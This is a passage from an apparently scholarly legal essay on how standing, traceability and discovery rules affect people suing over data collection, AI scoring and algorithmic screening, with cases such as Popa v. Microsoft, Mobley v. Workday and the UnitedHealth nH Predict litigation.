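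In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a Ninth Circuit panel held that Popa had no concrete injury. Judge Rakoff, writing for the panel, found nothing embarrassing or private in the recording and compared Microsoft's Clarity software to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. He wrote that the common law protected only four specific kinds of privacy, not a "free-roaming privacy right," so violating a privacy statute was not automatically an injury.

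The comparison is reasonable for someone looking at pet food, but a shopper can see the clerk, and the clerk does not record everything the shopper does. Rakoff acknowledged that recording medical or financial information might be different. He also distinguished an earlier case in which Facebook had allegedly tracked people across other websites and built what the court called a "cradle-to-grave profile" of them.

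Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* describes a similar result from October 2025, when a California court dismissed a suit over "device fingerprints" collected from Politico readers. In *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, Goldman expects most or all such cases in the circuit to fail. Plaintiffs might succeed if the recording had led to something worse, such as identity theft, but he points out that they will seldom have evidence of this before discovery. They therefore face the same circular problem, because they need discovery to learn what happened to the recording but must show an injury to get discovery.

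### Stolen license numbers

In the spring of 2022, hackers obtained the driver's license numbers of nearly 3 million people from Elephant, a group of insurance companies. Elephant's website filled in a person's license number when someone entered details such as the person's name, address and date of birth. According to the plaintiffs, the hackers entered details that were already public.

In *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, Judge Richardson (2025) held for the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit that only two of the four plaintiffs, Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes, could seek damages. They had found their license numbers on the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data, while the other two, Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw, had not.

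Richardson compared their harm to public disclosure of private information, another traditional privacy claim. Elephant objected that it had disclosed nothing, since hackers had stolen the numbers. Richardson answered that *TransUnion* requires courts to compare harms, not legal elements. Someone locked in a closet for a day has lost that day even if the confinement was an accident, and people whose private numbers are on the dark web have likewise lost control of them, whoever is to blame. In his view, the claims over unread alerts in *TransUnion* failed because a reputation suffers only when others learn of the statement, not because publication is an element of defamation.

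Bias and Shaw still lacked standing under that reasoning. As far as they could show, only the hackers had their numbers, and telling a few people is a different kind of harm from telling the public. They also could not rely on distress or the time they had spent checking their accounts, because they had not shown that further harm was imminent.

None of the four could seek an injunction. The Fourth Circuit had earlier held that a 33 percent chance of identity theft was too low to be a substantial risk. Cardenas and Holmes would need a thief to acquire their numbers, combine them with other personal information, and do both before the numbers changed. Even if each step had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 34 percent. Richardson acknowledged that several other appeals courts had found standing in similar cases, but thought they had not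 explained how likely each step was.

Cardenas and Holmes won this part of the case because they had found the listings. If criminals had passed around Bias's number privately, Bias might have been in as much danger but would have had no evidence to show a judge.

### Google's Gemini assistant

Two Google users sued over Gemini, the company's AI model, which can work inside its email, chat and video services. They said Google had switched it on by default after letting people choose, and that it tracked their private communications without consent. On July 7, 2026, Judge Noel Wise, who also decided the Stanford newspaper case, dismissed the suit but gave them 21 days to amend it.

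Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes Judge Wise as saying that the plaintiffs "have not observed their data being used by Gemini," for example through targeted advertisements or personalized suggestions. They had listed kinds of sensitive information that Gemini could have accessed, but had not identified any of their own data that it accessed. According to Wen, a lawyer writing on a law firm's class-action blog, Wise also refused to let them seek an injunction because they could remove any future risk by turning off the feature.

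The plaintiffs were partly responsible for this result because they had alleged mostly what Gemini could do. But a system can read someone's emails without changing the advertisements she sees, so visible effects are a poor test of whether it has read them. The court in *ACLU v. Clapper* had counted a computer search as an injury, but the ACLU could prove the government had its records.

The users then filed an amended complaint accusing Google of secretly letting Gemini scan their emails, messages and video chats, as MLex reported in August in *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). If they can plausibly allege that Gemini scanned every message while the feature was on, they will have a much better case than Popa had, because private emails are far more sensitive than a search for pet supplies.

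### Four kinds of AI score

The Supreme Court has not said how *TransUnion* applies to scores produced by AI. The answers below are inferences from the cases above.

Suppose an insurer's software gives a customer a high fraud score that nobody looks at or acts on. Because the insurer hasn't disclosed the score to a third party, she has no standing under *TransUnion* to seek damages, even if the score is wrong. She might still sue over how the insurer got the data, for example by reading her private messages, but that would be a different injury.

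People who challenge government records can face the same obstacle. In the Ninth Circuit's *Phillips v. U.S. Customs & Border Protection* (2023), three people sought an order to erase records that federal agencies had collected on them in a border surveillance program. The court held that keeping the records was not by itself a concrete injury, even if the agencies had obtained them illegally. The ACLU of Southern California's *Phillips v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes dossiers, photographs of 59 people, and passport alerts that led to interrogations. Past interrogations alone would not have given the plaintiffs standing to seek erasure, because erasing records protects people against future use of those records.

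Suppose a store's software infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant. The company still discloses nothing while it keeps the inference to itself. Her best argument is that the inference itself intrudes on her private life, and the Facebook case gives her some support. But Rakoff looked at the information Clarity had collected, and a list of purchases may look harmless even if the conclusion drawn from it is not.

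If the store sells the inference to one landlord, it has disclosed it to a third party, but the woman may still lack standing. If the inference is false and damaging, she can compare the disclosure to defamation, which requires only one reader. If it is true, defamation does not fit, and under Richardson's approach telling one landlord is not telling the public. An accurate secret inference may therefore be harder to challenge than a false one, unless she loses the apartment because of it.

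A score that one agency sends to another is more likely to count as disclosed. A foreign government is clearly a third party, and EFF says that American officials shared sensitive information about the people in *Phillips* with Mexico. A city and a federal agency are also separate. Two departments of the same city are a harder case, because the majority in *TransUnion* noted that many courts did not treat messages within a company as publication. The better answer is that the police are a third party when another department sends them a score, since they can stop and arrest people based on it. The plaintiff would also have to show that the score conveys something damaging about her. "High risk of violence" clearly does, but a bare number might not.

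The hardest case is a score that goes straight into another model. If both models belong to the same company and nothing happens as a result, there is no disclosure. If a screening company sends the score to a bank's lending model, the score has left the screening company, but perhaps no human ever reads it. The bank could cite the footnote in *TransUnion* about information that is "merely processed."

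A court should still treat this as disclosure. The footnote concerned employees and printers who handled the alerts, not businesses that used them to make decisions. The majority also accepted that all 1,853 reports sent to creditors caused harm, without requiring proof that a person had read each one. If publication matters because it damages someone's standing with others, as Richardson reasoned, a bank's model does that damage when it lowers her credit limit. If the model rejects her loan application, she has a tangible injury anyway, though she must still trace the rejection to the score.

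### The 5,000 flagged riders

In the transit example, the 50 riders whom police stopped have an injury whether or not the flag itself counts as one. Whether the other 4,950 flagged riders have an injury depends on where their flags were sent.

If the agency sent police only the 50 riders' flags, the remaining flags are like the 6,332 unread alerts. If it sent the full list, all 5,000 riders are closer to the 1,853, because being called suspicious to the police is at least as damaging as being called a potential terrorist to a car dealer. The city might answer that its transit agency and police are one organization, or that no officer opened the list. The city could not use the first answer if it had also sent the list to a federal agency.

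A flagged rider can also argue that the scan violated her constitutional rights, since the *TransUnion* majority accepted that harms specified by the Constitution can be concrete. But this argument concerns the scan, which all 1,000,000 riders went through. The plaintiffs in *Phillips* also relied on the Constitution, but that did not make keeping a record an injury. Suits under biometric privacy laws offer another route.

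A flagged rider's 1 percent chance of being stopped would not support an injunction, since the Fourth Circuit found even 33 percent too low. If the agency planned to send the whole list to police next month, disclosure would be nearly certain, and a rider who could prove she was on the list would have a strong case for blocking it.

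## People excluded by an algorithm they cannot see

A person filtered out by software may have lost something as concrete as a job or an apartment. She has to connect that loss to the software, and how hard that is depends on what she knows. Some people never learn that there was anything to apply for. Others know that a company refused them but not how it decided, and a few can name the tool it used.

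### Apartment ads with an age limit

Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., wanted to rent an apartment in 2018 and early 2019. Several property managers were advertising apartments in the area on Facebook but had limited the ads to users aged 50 or younger. Opiotennione looked for ads in her News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook selects for each user. She found nothing suitable and bought a home instead. When she learned about the age limit, she sued the property managers for discrimination.

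In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), three Fourth Circuit judges agreed that Opiotennione had no standing to sue over ads she said were targeted at younger people. Judge Rushing wrote that her injury was not particularized, because millions of people had not seen the ads, including many under 50. Opiotennione replied that her injury was losing the same chance as younger people to receive them. The court answered that anyone outside the targeted groups could then sue, and that nothing connected her personally to the companies. She had not asked them for information, and she did not claim to have used a search engine or Facebook's search function.

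Facebook's delivery algorithm made Opiotennione's case harder. An advertiser describes its audience but pays for a limited number of displays or clicks, so Facebook's machine-learning software selects which members of that audience get the ad. The advertisers in her case had also targeted people by other traits, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods. The court therefore thought it speculative that she would have received the ads without the age limit.

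Suppose each ad reached 5 percent of the people eligible to see it. Without the age limit, Opiotennione would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing any one ad and, if the chances were independent, an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one of 40. The chances probably were not independent, because the same software used the same data about her each time. It might have shown her apartment ads constantly or almost never, and only Facebook could find out which.

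The court's best reason was that the ads merely linked to public websites where anyone could find the apartments. That reason would not apply to a job advertised only through targeted ads. Her failure to ask is a weaker reason, because a person can't ask about an ad she doesn't know exists. Facebook let people click on an ad to learn why they had received it, but someone who never received the ad couldn't do that.

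### An equal chance as an injury

Courts sometimes treat the loss of an equal chance as an injury. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), contractors challenged a program that reserved some city contracts for minority-owned businesses. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to show they would have won a contract, only that they were able and ready to bid and that the program kept them from competing on an equal basis.

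The Fourth Circuit distinguished that case because the city had barred the contractors from competing for particular contracts. Opiotennione was ready to rent, just as the contractors were ready to bid, but by her own account the property managers would have accepted her if she had applied. The age limit therefore affected only who heard about the apartments.

The equal-chance rule could help many people rejected by software, because they would not have to prove that a fair system would have chosen them. They would still have to prove that the software put them at a disadvantage. The contractors could read the city's rule in an ordinance, while a job applicant usually can't see how software ranks her.

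The rule is also more useful for changing a system than for winning damages. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), a white applicant said a university had rejected him because of his race. The Supreme Court held that the government does not owe damages for considering race if it proves it would have rejected the applicant anyway.

### Two people, one search

Rosemarie Vargas had better evidence than Opiotennione. She was a disabled Hispanic single parent in New York City who found no ads for Manhattan housing when she searched on Facebook. In early 2019 she sat beside a white friend while both ran the same search on Facebook Marketplace. The friend got more ads, for places Vargas would have preferred. Vargas and others sued Facebook for giving housing advertisers tools to exclude people like them.

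In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges found that Vargas had standing. The trial judge had faulted her for not identifying the ads she had missed, but the majority replied that she was accusing Facebook of concealing those ads. Only paid ads used the targeting tools, and Vargas had not said whether the ads her friend saw were paid, but the majority thought it plausible that at least one was. If she could not prove this later, she would lose her claim, but not for lack of standing.

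Judge Owens, dissenting, pointed out that Facebook labels paid ads "Sponsored," so users can identify them. He also thought Vargas had not ruled out an innocent explanation, such as a lack of suitable housing on Facebook. The friend's results are some evidence against that explanation, but Owens was right that the two women could have checked the labels.

The Fourth Circuit distinguished *Vargas* because Vargas had searched for housing and had seen someone else get different results. Suing Facebook also helped Vargas, because Facebook had created the categories, sorted users into them and run the delivery software. Opiotennione sued the advertisers, who could blame Facebook's algorithm for deciding who received the ads. *Vargas* is not binding precedent, but *Opiotennione* binds federal trial courts in the Fourth Circuit.

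Civil-rights groups have long used people called testers to compare results in this way. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a landlord's staff told a Black tester that no apartments were available and told a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she had never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives every person a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester had no such claim, because the staff had told him the truth.

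Testing is harder when a system uses many facts about each person. Vargas and her friend ran the same search, but Facebook also had data on each woman's age, location and past activity, and any of these might explain the difference. Repeating the test with closely matched pairs helps. If ten pairs run the search and the white tester gets more ads every time, the probability of that happening by chance is less than 1 in 1,000. But the white testers might still share some other trait that the software uses.

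Testers could control more of these factors by creating accounts that differ in only one respect. But the company might then argue that it had misled an invented user rather than the tester. Vargas avoided that objection by using her own account.

### Refused, but unsure whether software decided

A patient usually knows that her insurer refused to pay, but often not whether software was involved. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, patients alleged that Cigna used a system called PxDx to check diagnoses against a list of approved procedures, and that its doctors then signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna said publicly that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected these patients. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go forward.

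An unpaid bill is an injury, but a patient can trace it to PxDx only if the system handled her claim. If a doctor read her file and refused payment, her dispute is with the doctor's decision. Automation might be suggested by a very fast denial or by the denial of a procedure that news reports have linked to the system. The insurer's records would show whether PxDx handled the claim.

She may not need to prove that PxDx processed her claim, however. If her policy covered the treatment, she can sue for the money whether a doctor or a program denied the claim. Proof that PxDx was involved matters mainly if she wants a court to change the system or to let her represent other patients.

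### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, could name the software involved in his job applications. He applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that take applications through Workday, which also sells AI tools for screening them. All of the employers rejected him, and he sued Workday in February 2023.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's software had automatically rejected Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications. She was deciding whether he had stated a legal claim, not whether he had standing, but the same inference helps to trace the rejections to Workday. According to the Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections, his allegations about biased training data, and the timing of the rejection emails, some of which arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

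The timing is good evidence that a machine sent the rejections, but not that AI made the decisions. An employer can also automatically reject everyone who gives a disqualifying answer to one question, such as saying they have no license. The number of rejections is stronger evidence if qualified people often pass screening. If they pass 5 percent of the time, the chance of 100 straight rejections is only 0.6 percent. If they pass 2 percent of the time, the chance is 13 percent, and many unlucky applicants would have a record like Mobley's.

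In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age-discrimination claim. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes her answer that they shared the injury of being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates." This is the same equal-chance rule, but she used it to decide whether the applicants belonged in one case.

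Most of those applicants could not know whether an employer had used Workday's AI on them. Under Judge Lin's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (Northern District of California, 2025), an applicant needed to know only that she was over 40 and had applied through Workday's platform. An outside administrator would check the employers she named against Workday's list of customers that had used its AI features. If any matched and she joined the case, the lawyers would ask those employers whether the software had recommended her. The plaintiffs would eventually have to prove that it had not.

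The plan lets people join before they have the hidden facts, and it makes the companies do much of the work of finding them. But it was possible only because Mobley's unusual record of rejections had already got the case past Workday's motion to dismiss, and someone with three rejections probably could not have started the case.

More than 15,000 people had joined the group by November 10, 2026, when Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company said there was no evidence its AI had scored them. Workday also opposed broader classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it said could include millions of applicants. It argued that each employer switches on and configures the features, and described itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge."

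The hearing on breaking up the group is set for March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In March 2026 a ruling kept alive the plaintiffs' claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it to (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). In July Judge Lin refused Workday an early appeal on disparate impact as it applied to age. But according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs also lost a dispute that year, when the court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data as privileged communication with its lawyers.

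### A report the applicant could not get

Carmen Arroyo knew which company had screened her son Mikhail, but it took her more than seven months to learn what it had found. A 2015 accident had left Mikhail with a severe brain injury, and Arroyo wanted him to live with her in a larger apartment in her building in Connecticut. WinnResidential, which managed the building, screened applicants with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records and reports those that meet a landlord's criteria. WinnResidential rejected Mikhail in April 2016. Its on-site staff could see only that the search had found a record.

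The Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) describes Arroyo's attempts to get the report. WinnResidential's letter explaining Mikhail's right to see his file never reached the family. In June she sent CoreLogic an incomplete form and a copy of a court certificate showing that she was his conservator, the person legally responsible for his affairs. The postal service returned CoreLogic's reply. In September the company told her it needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who lacked the mental capacity to grant one. In November it agreed to accept the certificate if the copy showed the court's seal. She sent another copy, but the seal was not visible on that one either.

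In December 2016 WinnResidential finally told Arroyo that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She got the charge dismissed, and Mikhail moved in the following June, ten days after a hearing before Connecticut's civil-rights commission. Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018.

On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit held that the center lacked standing because, like the medical associations in the abortion-drug case, it had only spent money opposing the defendant. The center had investigated CoreLogic, helped applicants and changed its training programs. The court distinguished this from *Havens*, where the defendant had harmed a housing group's counseling service. The center had tried to drop its claims five months after oral argument, but the court refused and ruled on them.

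Arroyo had standing but lost her discrimination claim. She argued that screening by criminal record disproportionately excludes Hispanic applicants. The court agreed that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a company that is not a landlord. But it held that such a company is liable only if it directly causes the denial, and that CoreLogic had not done so. WinnResidential had chosen which kinds of records counted and how old they could be, hidden the details from its on-site staff, and made the decision.

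This requirement of direct cause is part of the claim itself, and it is stricter than the traceability needed for standing. A plaintiff can therefore have standing to sue a screening company and still lose because a landlord's choice came between the company's conduct and the plaintiff's harm.

The court gave much weight to discretion that WinnResidential barely used. WinnResidential had told the state commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Its leasing agent simply told Arroyo that Mikhail had failed. The court answered that WinnResidential had set up the system that way. That is a fair reason to hold the landlord responsible, and Arroyo settled with it. But a ruling against one landlord would not change a product that many others use.

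CoreLogic also won on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The trial judge had ordered it to pay $1,000 plus punitive damages for demanding a document that Arroyo could not produce. The appeals court reversed because she had never sent a valid copy of the certificate, even after CoreLogic told her what was wrong. The court did reject CoreLogic's argument that the delay injured nobody, explaining in a footnote that an earlier copy of the file would have let Arroyo get the charge dismissed sooner.

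Workday can argue that its software resembles CrimSAFE, since employers configure it and make the final decisions. But *CoreLogic* does not bind courts in California, and the allegations differ. CrimSAFE matched public records against criteria that the landlord had selected. Mobley alleges that Workday's own models rank people and reject some of them automatically. If he can prove that, the employer did not really make a separate choice between the software's decision and the rejection. The Ninth Circuit also refused in *Vargas* to treat Facebook as a passive supplier merely because advertisers had chosen whom to exclude.

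### When many factors feed one decision

The Supreme Court's most demanding recent decision on traceability is *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts, mostly about Covid-19 and elections. Six justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction. Justice Barrett wrote that they had to link a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's restriction of a particular person's posts on the same topic. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had sometimes acted before the officials contacted them.

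A recruiter who uses a score is in a similar position to those platforms, because she might have rejected the applicant anyway. The factors inside the score raise the same problem. Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone who scores below 600. It deducts 15 points for signs of age and 20 for a gap in employment, and three applicants have lost points for both.

| Applicant | Score | Without the age deduction | Without either deduction |
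|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 590 | 605 | 625 |
| Beth | 570 | 585 | 605 |
| Carol | 500 | 515 | 535 |

Only Ana can show that she would have advanced without the age deduction. Beth would still have failed without it, but she would have passed if the software had ignored both age and the gap. Carol would have failed in any case. A court that required each woman to trace her rejection to the age deduction would hear only Ana's case. Under the equal-chance rule, all three have the same injury because the software took points from each for her age. *Lesage* suggests that Carol should not receive money for that injury, but she could still ask the court to stop the practice.

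Machine-learning models rarely have a separate penalty for age that someone could remove. They may infer age from a combination of graduation dates, job titles and other details, and the employer may not know it. If a judge applies *Murthy* by asking which factor caused a rejection, there may be no answer. A better question is whether a version of the model without the bias would have treated the applicant differently. Experts could test that only if they had access to the model.

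There is also a good argument for applying *Murthy* less strictly to software. That case involved dozens of officials and several platforms, each making its own decisions, so evidence about one decision proved little about another. A single model with fixed settings applies the same method to everyone, so evidence that it disadvantages older applicants in general proves more about each of them than it would if many recruiters had decided separately. The argument is weaker when every employer configures the tool differently, as Workday says its customers do.

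In the transit example, police stopped 50 of the 5,000 flagged riders, so officers evidently used some discretion. A rider who was stopped may not know whether the system had flagged her. If police stopped only 10 of the 995,000 other riders in the same period, the probability that she had been flagged is 50 in 60, or about 83 percent. If they stopped 950 of the others for ordinary reasons, the probability is 5 percent. With the 83 percent figure, she could plausibly allege in a complaint that her stop was linked to a flag, but only the city has the numbers needed to calculate it.

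### Which cases reach federal judges

For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and their colleagues at the University of Washington counted the AI disputes in federal court opinions. They searched a government archive for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning, with a final search on April 25, 2026. They found 727 that used the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages and removed 168 in which AI was not central. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted most of the remaining 559 by subject, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50.

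The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in lawsuits, often by people who filed documents written by a chatbot. Another 135 were about intellectual property and 86 about consumer protection. Data protection accounted for 43, harmful conduct for 38 and anticompetitive behavior for 18. Only 22 concerned discrimination and fairness, including *Mobley* and *Opiotennione*.

Discrimination is less common in the opinions than in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms that Yu and Hutson used for comparison. In the database, 147 incidents, or about 15 percent, involved discrimination or unequal performance across groups. The 22 discrimination opinions are about 4 percent of all the opinions, or about 6 percent if one leaves out those about chatbot filings and other uses of AI in court.

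The comparison cannot show that standing causes the gap. Yu and Hutson conclude that obstacles such as standing and arbitration often end cases early, but they counted opinions by subject, not by outcome. The gap may also exist because victims settle, sue in state court, or lack proof that a company meant to discriminate. Nor does the number of opinions reveal the number of lawsuits, since one lawsuit can produce several opinions and many produce none.

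The researchers acknowledge that the search terms also miss some relevant cases. The opinion in *Vargas*, for example, refers to "algorithms" and uses neither term.

People who never learn that software excluded them do not sue, so they cannot appear in the opinions. They are probably missing from the incident database too, because somebody has to notice a harm before reporting it. If Opiotennione had never found out about the age limit, she would not appear in either source.

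## Whether discovery can supply the missing facts

Many of the plaintiffs described so far lacked a fact that the defendant could easily have looked up. Cigna could check whether PxDx had handled a patient's claim, and Facebook could check who had received an ad. Discovery can compel a company to hand over such facts, but it usually begins only after the plaintiff survives a motion to dismiss, and she may need the facts to defeat that motion.

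### Why discovery comes too late

For fifty years, at least in theory, a federal judge could dismiss a complaint only if the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle her to win. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in Justice Souter's opinion in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused the big regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete, but relied on the fact that the companies had all behaved the same way. The Court held that a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim plausible. Those facts must raise "a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of the agreement, but they need not make the agreement probable.

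*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that the standard also applies outside antitrust law, as *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009), a Harvard Law Review survey, explains. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim whom the government detained after the September 11 attacks, said that the Attorney General and the FBI director had approved harsh treatment of detainees because of their religion and origin. Over Souter's dissent, five justices called this a bare conclusion, which a judge need not assume to be true. Only the two officials knew what they had intended, and Iqbal could not question them about it without a better complaint.

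Judges apply the same test to allegations of standing. In the transit example, a rider's 1 in 200 chance of having been flagged makes her claim possible but hardly plausible. The Second Circuit softened the rule in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), which lets a plaintiff allege facts "on information and belief," meaning without firsthand knowledge, when only the defendant has those facts. Judges still usually expect some other fact that makes the belief reasonable.

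Because standing determines whether the court can hear the case, the defendant can also dispute the facts immediately. If the transit agency files a sworn statement that it never flagged the rider, the judge no longer has to assume that the rider's allegations are true. The rider must then respond with evidence before she has obtained any through discovery.

### Discovery limited to standing

A judge can solve this problem by allowing brief discovery on standing alone. In *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that parties may use discovery to establish facts that bear on a court's jurisdiction. Any plaintiff in federal court can ask for this discovery, but judges have wide discretion over whether to allow it and generally expect more than a guess that the evidence exists. A sworn denial can help the plaintiff because it puts a specific fact in dispute. The Wikimedia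 Foundation obtained this kind of discovery against the NSA, but the government withheld the most important evidence as state secrets.

The federal rules do not automatically halt discovery when a defendant moves to dismiss, but judges often agree to a pause if the defendant requests one. Hartnett's *Taming Twombly, Even After Iqbal* (2010) examines discovery before the judge rules on the motion.

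### Showing the evidence only to the judge

At oral argument in *Clapper*, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' messages. The Supreme Court called this suggestion "puzzling" in a footnote. It reasoned that plaintiffs have to prove standing, so the government has no duty to disprove it by revealing its surveillance priorities. It added that, with such a procedure, a terrorist could sue and learn from the ruling whether he was a target.

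The point about the burden of proof is weak, because plaintiffs carry the burden on most issues in ordinary lawsuits and still get evidence from the other side. For example, a driver who claims that a truck's brakes were faulty has to prove it, but can get the trucking company's maintenance records through discovery.

The terrorist example is more serious, at least for surveillance of chosen targets. But a terrorist who sued would have to identify himself to the government, persuade a judge that his claim was plausible, and wait months or years for a ruling about surveillance that might already have ended.

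The example has no counterpart in most suits against companies. A tenant who learns that software scored her can't use that knowledge to escape detection, though a person committing insurance fraud might. Judges already inspect disputed documents privately in commercial cases, usually to decide whether a privilege covers them. But private inspection means that nobody on the plaintiff's side sees the evidence. A judge examining a scoring model alone could easily miss a flaw that the plaintiff's expert would find, although the judge can appoint an expert.

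### Questions before a lawsuit

Some states let people question a potential defendant before suing. Under Rule 202 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, a person can file a sworn petition to take testimony just to investigate whether she has a claim. The judge must first find that the likely benefit of the testimony outweighs the burden and expense. A rejected job applicant could use the rule to ask a hiring manager whether software screened her out.

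The Texas Supreme Court has narrowed the rule. In *In re Doe* (2014), it held that Texas courts must have jurisdiction over the person the petitioner expects to sue. This requirement protects many out-of-state software companies. The court must also have the power to hear the expected lawsuit, so a city's legal immunity may defeat a petition. Lower courts disagree about whether the petitioner can demand documents as well as testimony.

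New York's version, section 3102(c) of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, is stricter. It requires a court order, which judges generally grant only to someone who can already describe a valid claim. That person can use the rule to find out whom to sue. In 2009 Liskula Cohen, a model, used it to make Google identify an anonymous blogger who had insulted her. A tenant who knows she was denied an apartment because of a score might use it to learn which company sold the score, but not to find out whether anyone had scored her.

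Federal courts allow less discovery before a lawsuit, because Federal Rule 27 permits early testimony mainly to preserve evidence that might otherwise be lost. State judges generally can't order federal agencies to testify, so the Texas and New York rules don't help someone who suspects the NSA of surveillance.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Once discovery begins, a company may object that the plaintiff is asking for its trade secrets. This objection is much weaker than the state-secrets privilege, because the judge can issue a protective order. The order might let only the plaintiff's lawyers and experts see the source code, and only on a computer that the company controls.

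The secrecy helped the teachers in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's public schools rated teachers with a statistical model from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The software divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher with a result of −2.01 fell into the lowest of five categories, one below a teacher with −1.99. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

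The teachers knew their scores but could not check them. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. When the teachers asked for the method in discovery, the district answered that the method was a trade secret and that it did not have a copy. It gave the same answer to public-records requests. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's data would also have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

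The district did not contest the union's standing. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because they no longer existed. An appeals court held that due process entitled the controllers to run their own tests, and Smith thought teachers had the same right to check their scores. The district objected that the Constitution did not let the teachers put SAS out of business. Smith replied that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

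The judge let this claim continue but ruled for the district on the others. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union AFT, the district then agreed not to fire teachers over scores the teachers could not independently test. It also paid $237,000 in legal fees and expenses.

This was better for the teachers than a protective order, which would have let an expert inspect the software for one lawsuit but left every other teacher unable to check her score. But due process binds only governments, so a private employer could keep using the software. Smith's reasoning also depended on the teachers' legal right to keep their jobs, and a job applicant has no such right.

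### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs accused UnitedHealth of using an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. A judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the company had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

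In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into stages, beginning with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Limited discovery of this kind can help a plaintiff who lacks proof of standing, but here it would have helped UnitedHealth, which could have sought summary judgment before the plaintiffs saw the wider evidence. The court refused on September 8. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge expected the split to cause delays and duplicated work.

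The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. The company also had to name the developers and the members of its internal AI review board. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the plaintiffs to seek records back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so that they could compare its practices before and after. She cited a Senate report that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using the tool.

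The judge refused to order production of the tool's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That is reasonable when the dispute is about who made the decisions, since emails and training materials can probably show that better than code. Patients who claimed that the software discriminated against them would have a much stronger argument for seeing the data and rules.

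In May 2026, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) extended the time to produce the documents and reset the deadlines for discovery and class certification. In August, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) objected that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defense more than a year after the deadline.

### Requests, audits and leaks

People can also look for evidence without suing over the system. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records and sue over a refusal without showing that the system harmed them. These requests work best for contracts, manuals and policies, which can prove that a system exists.

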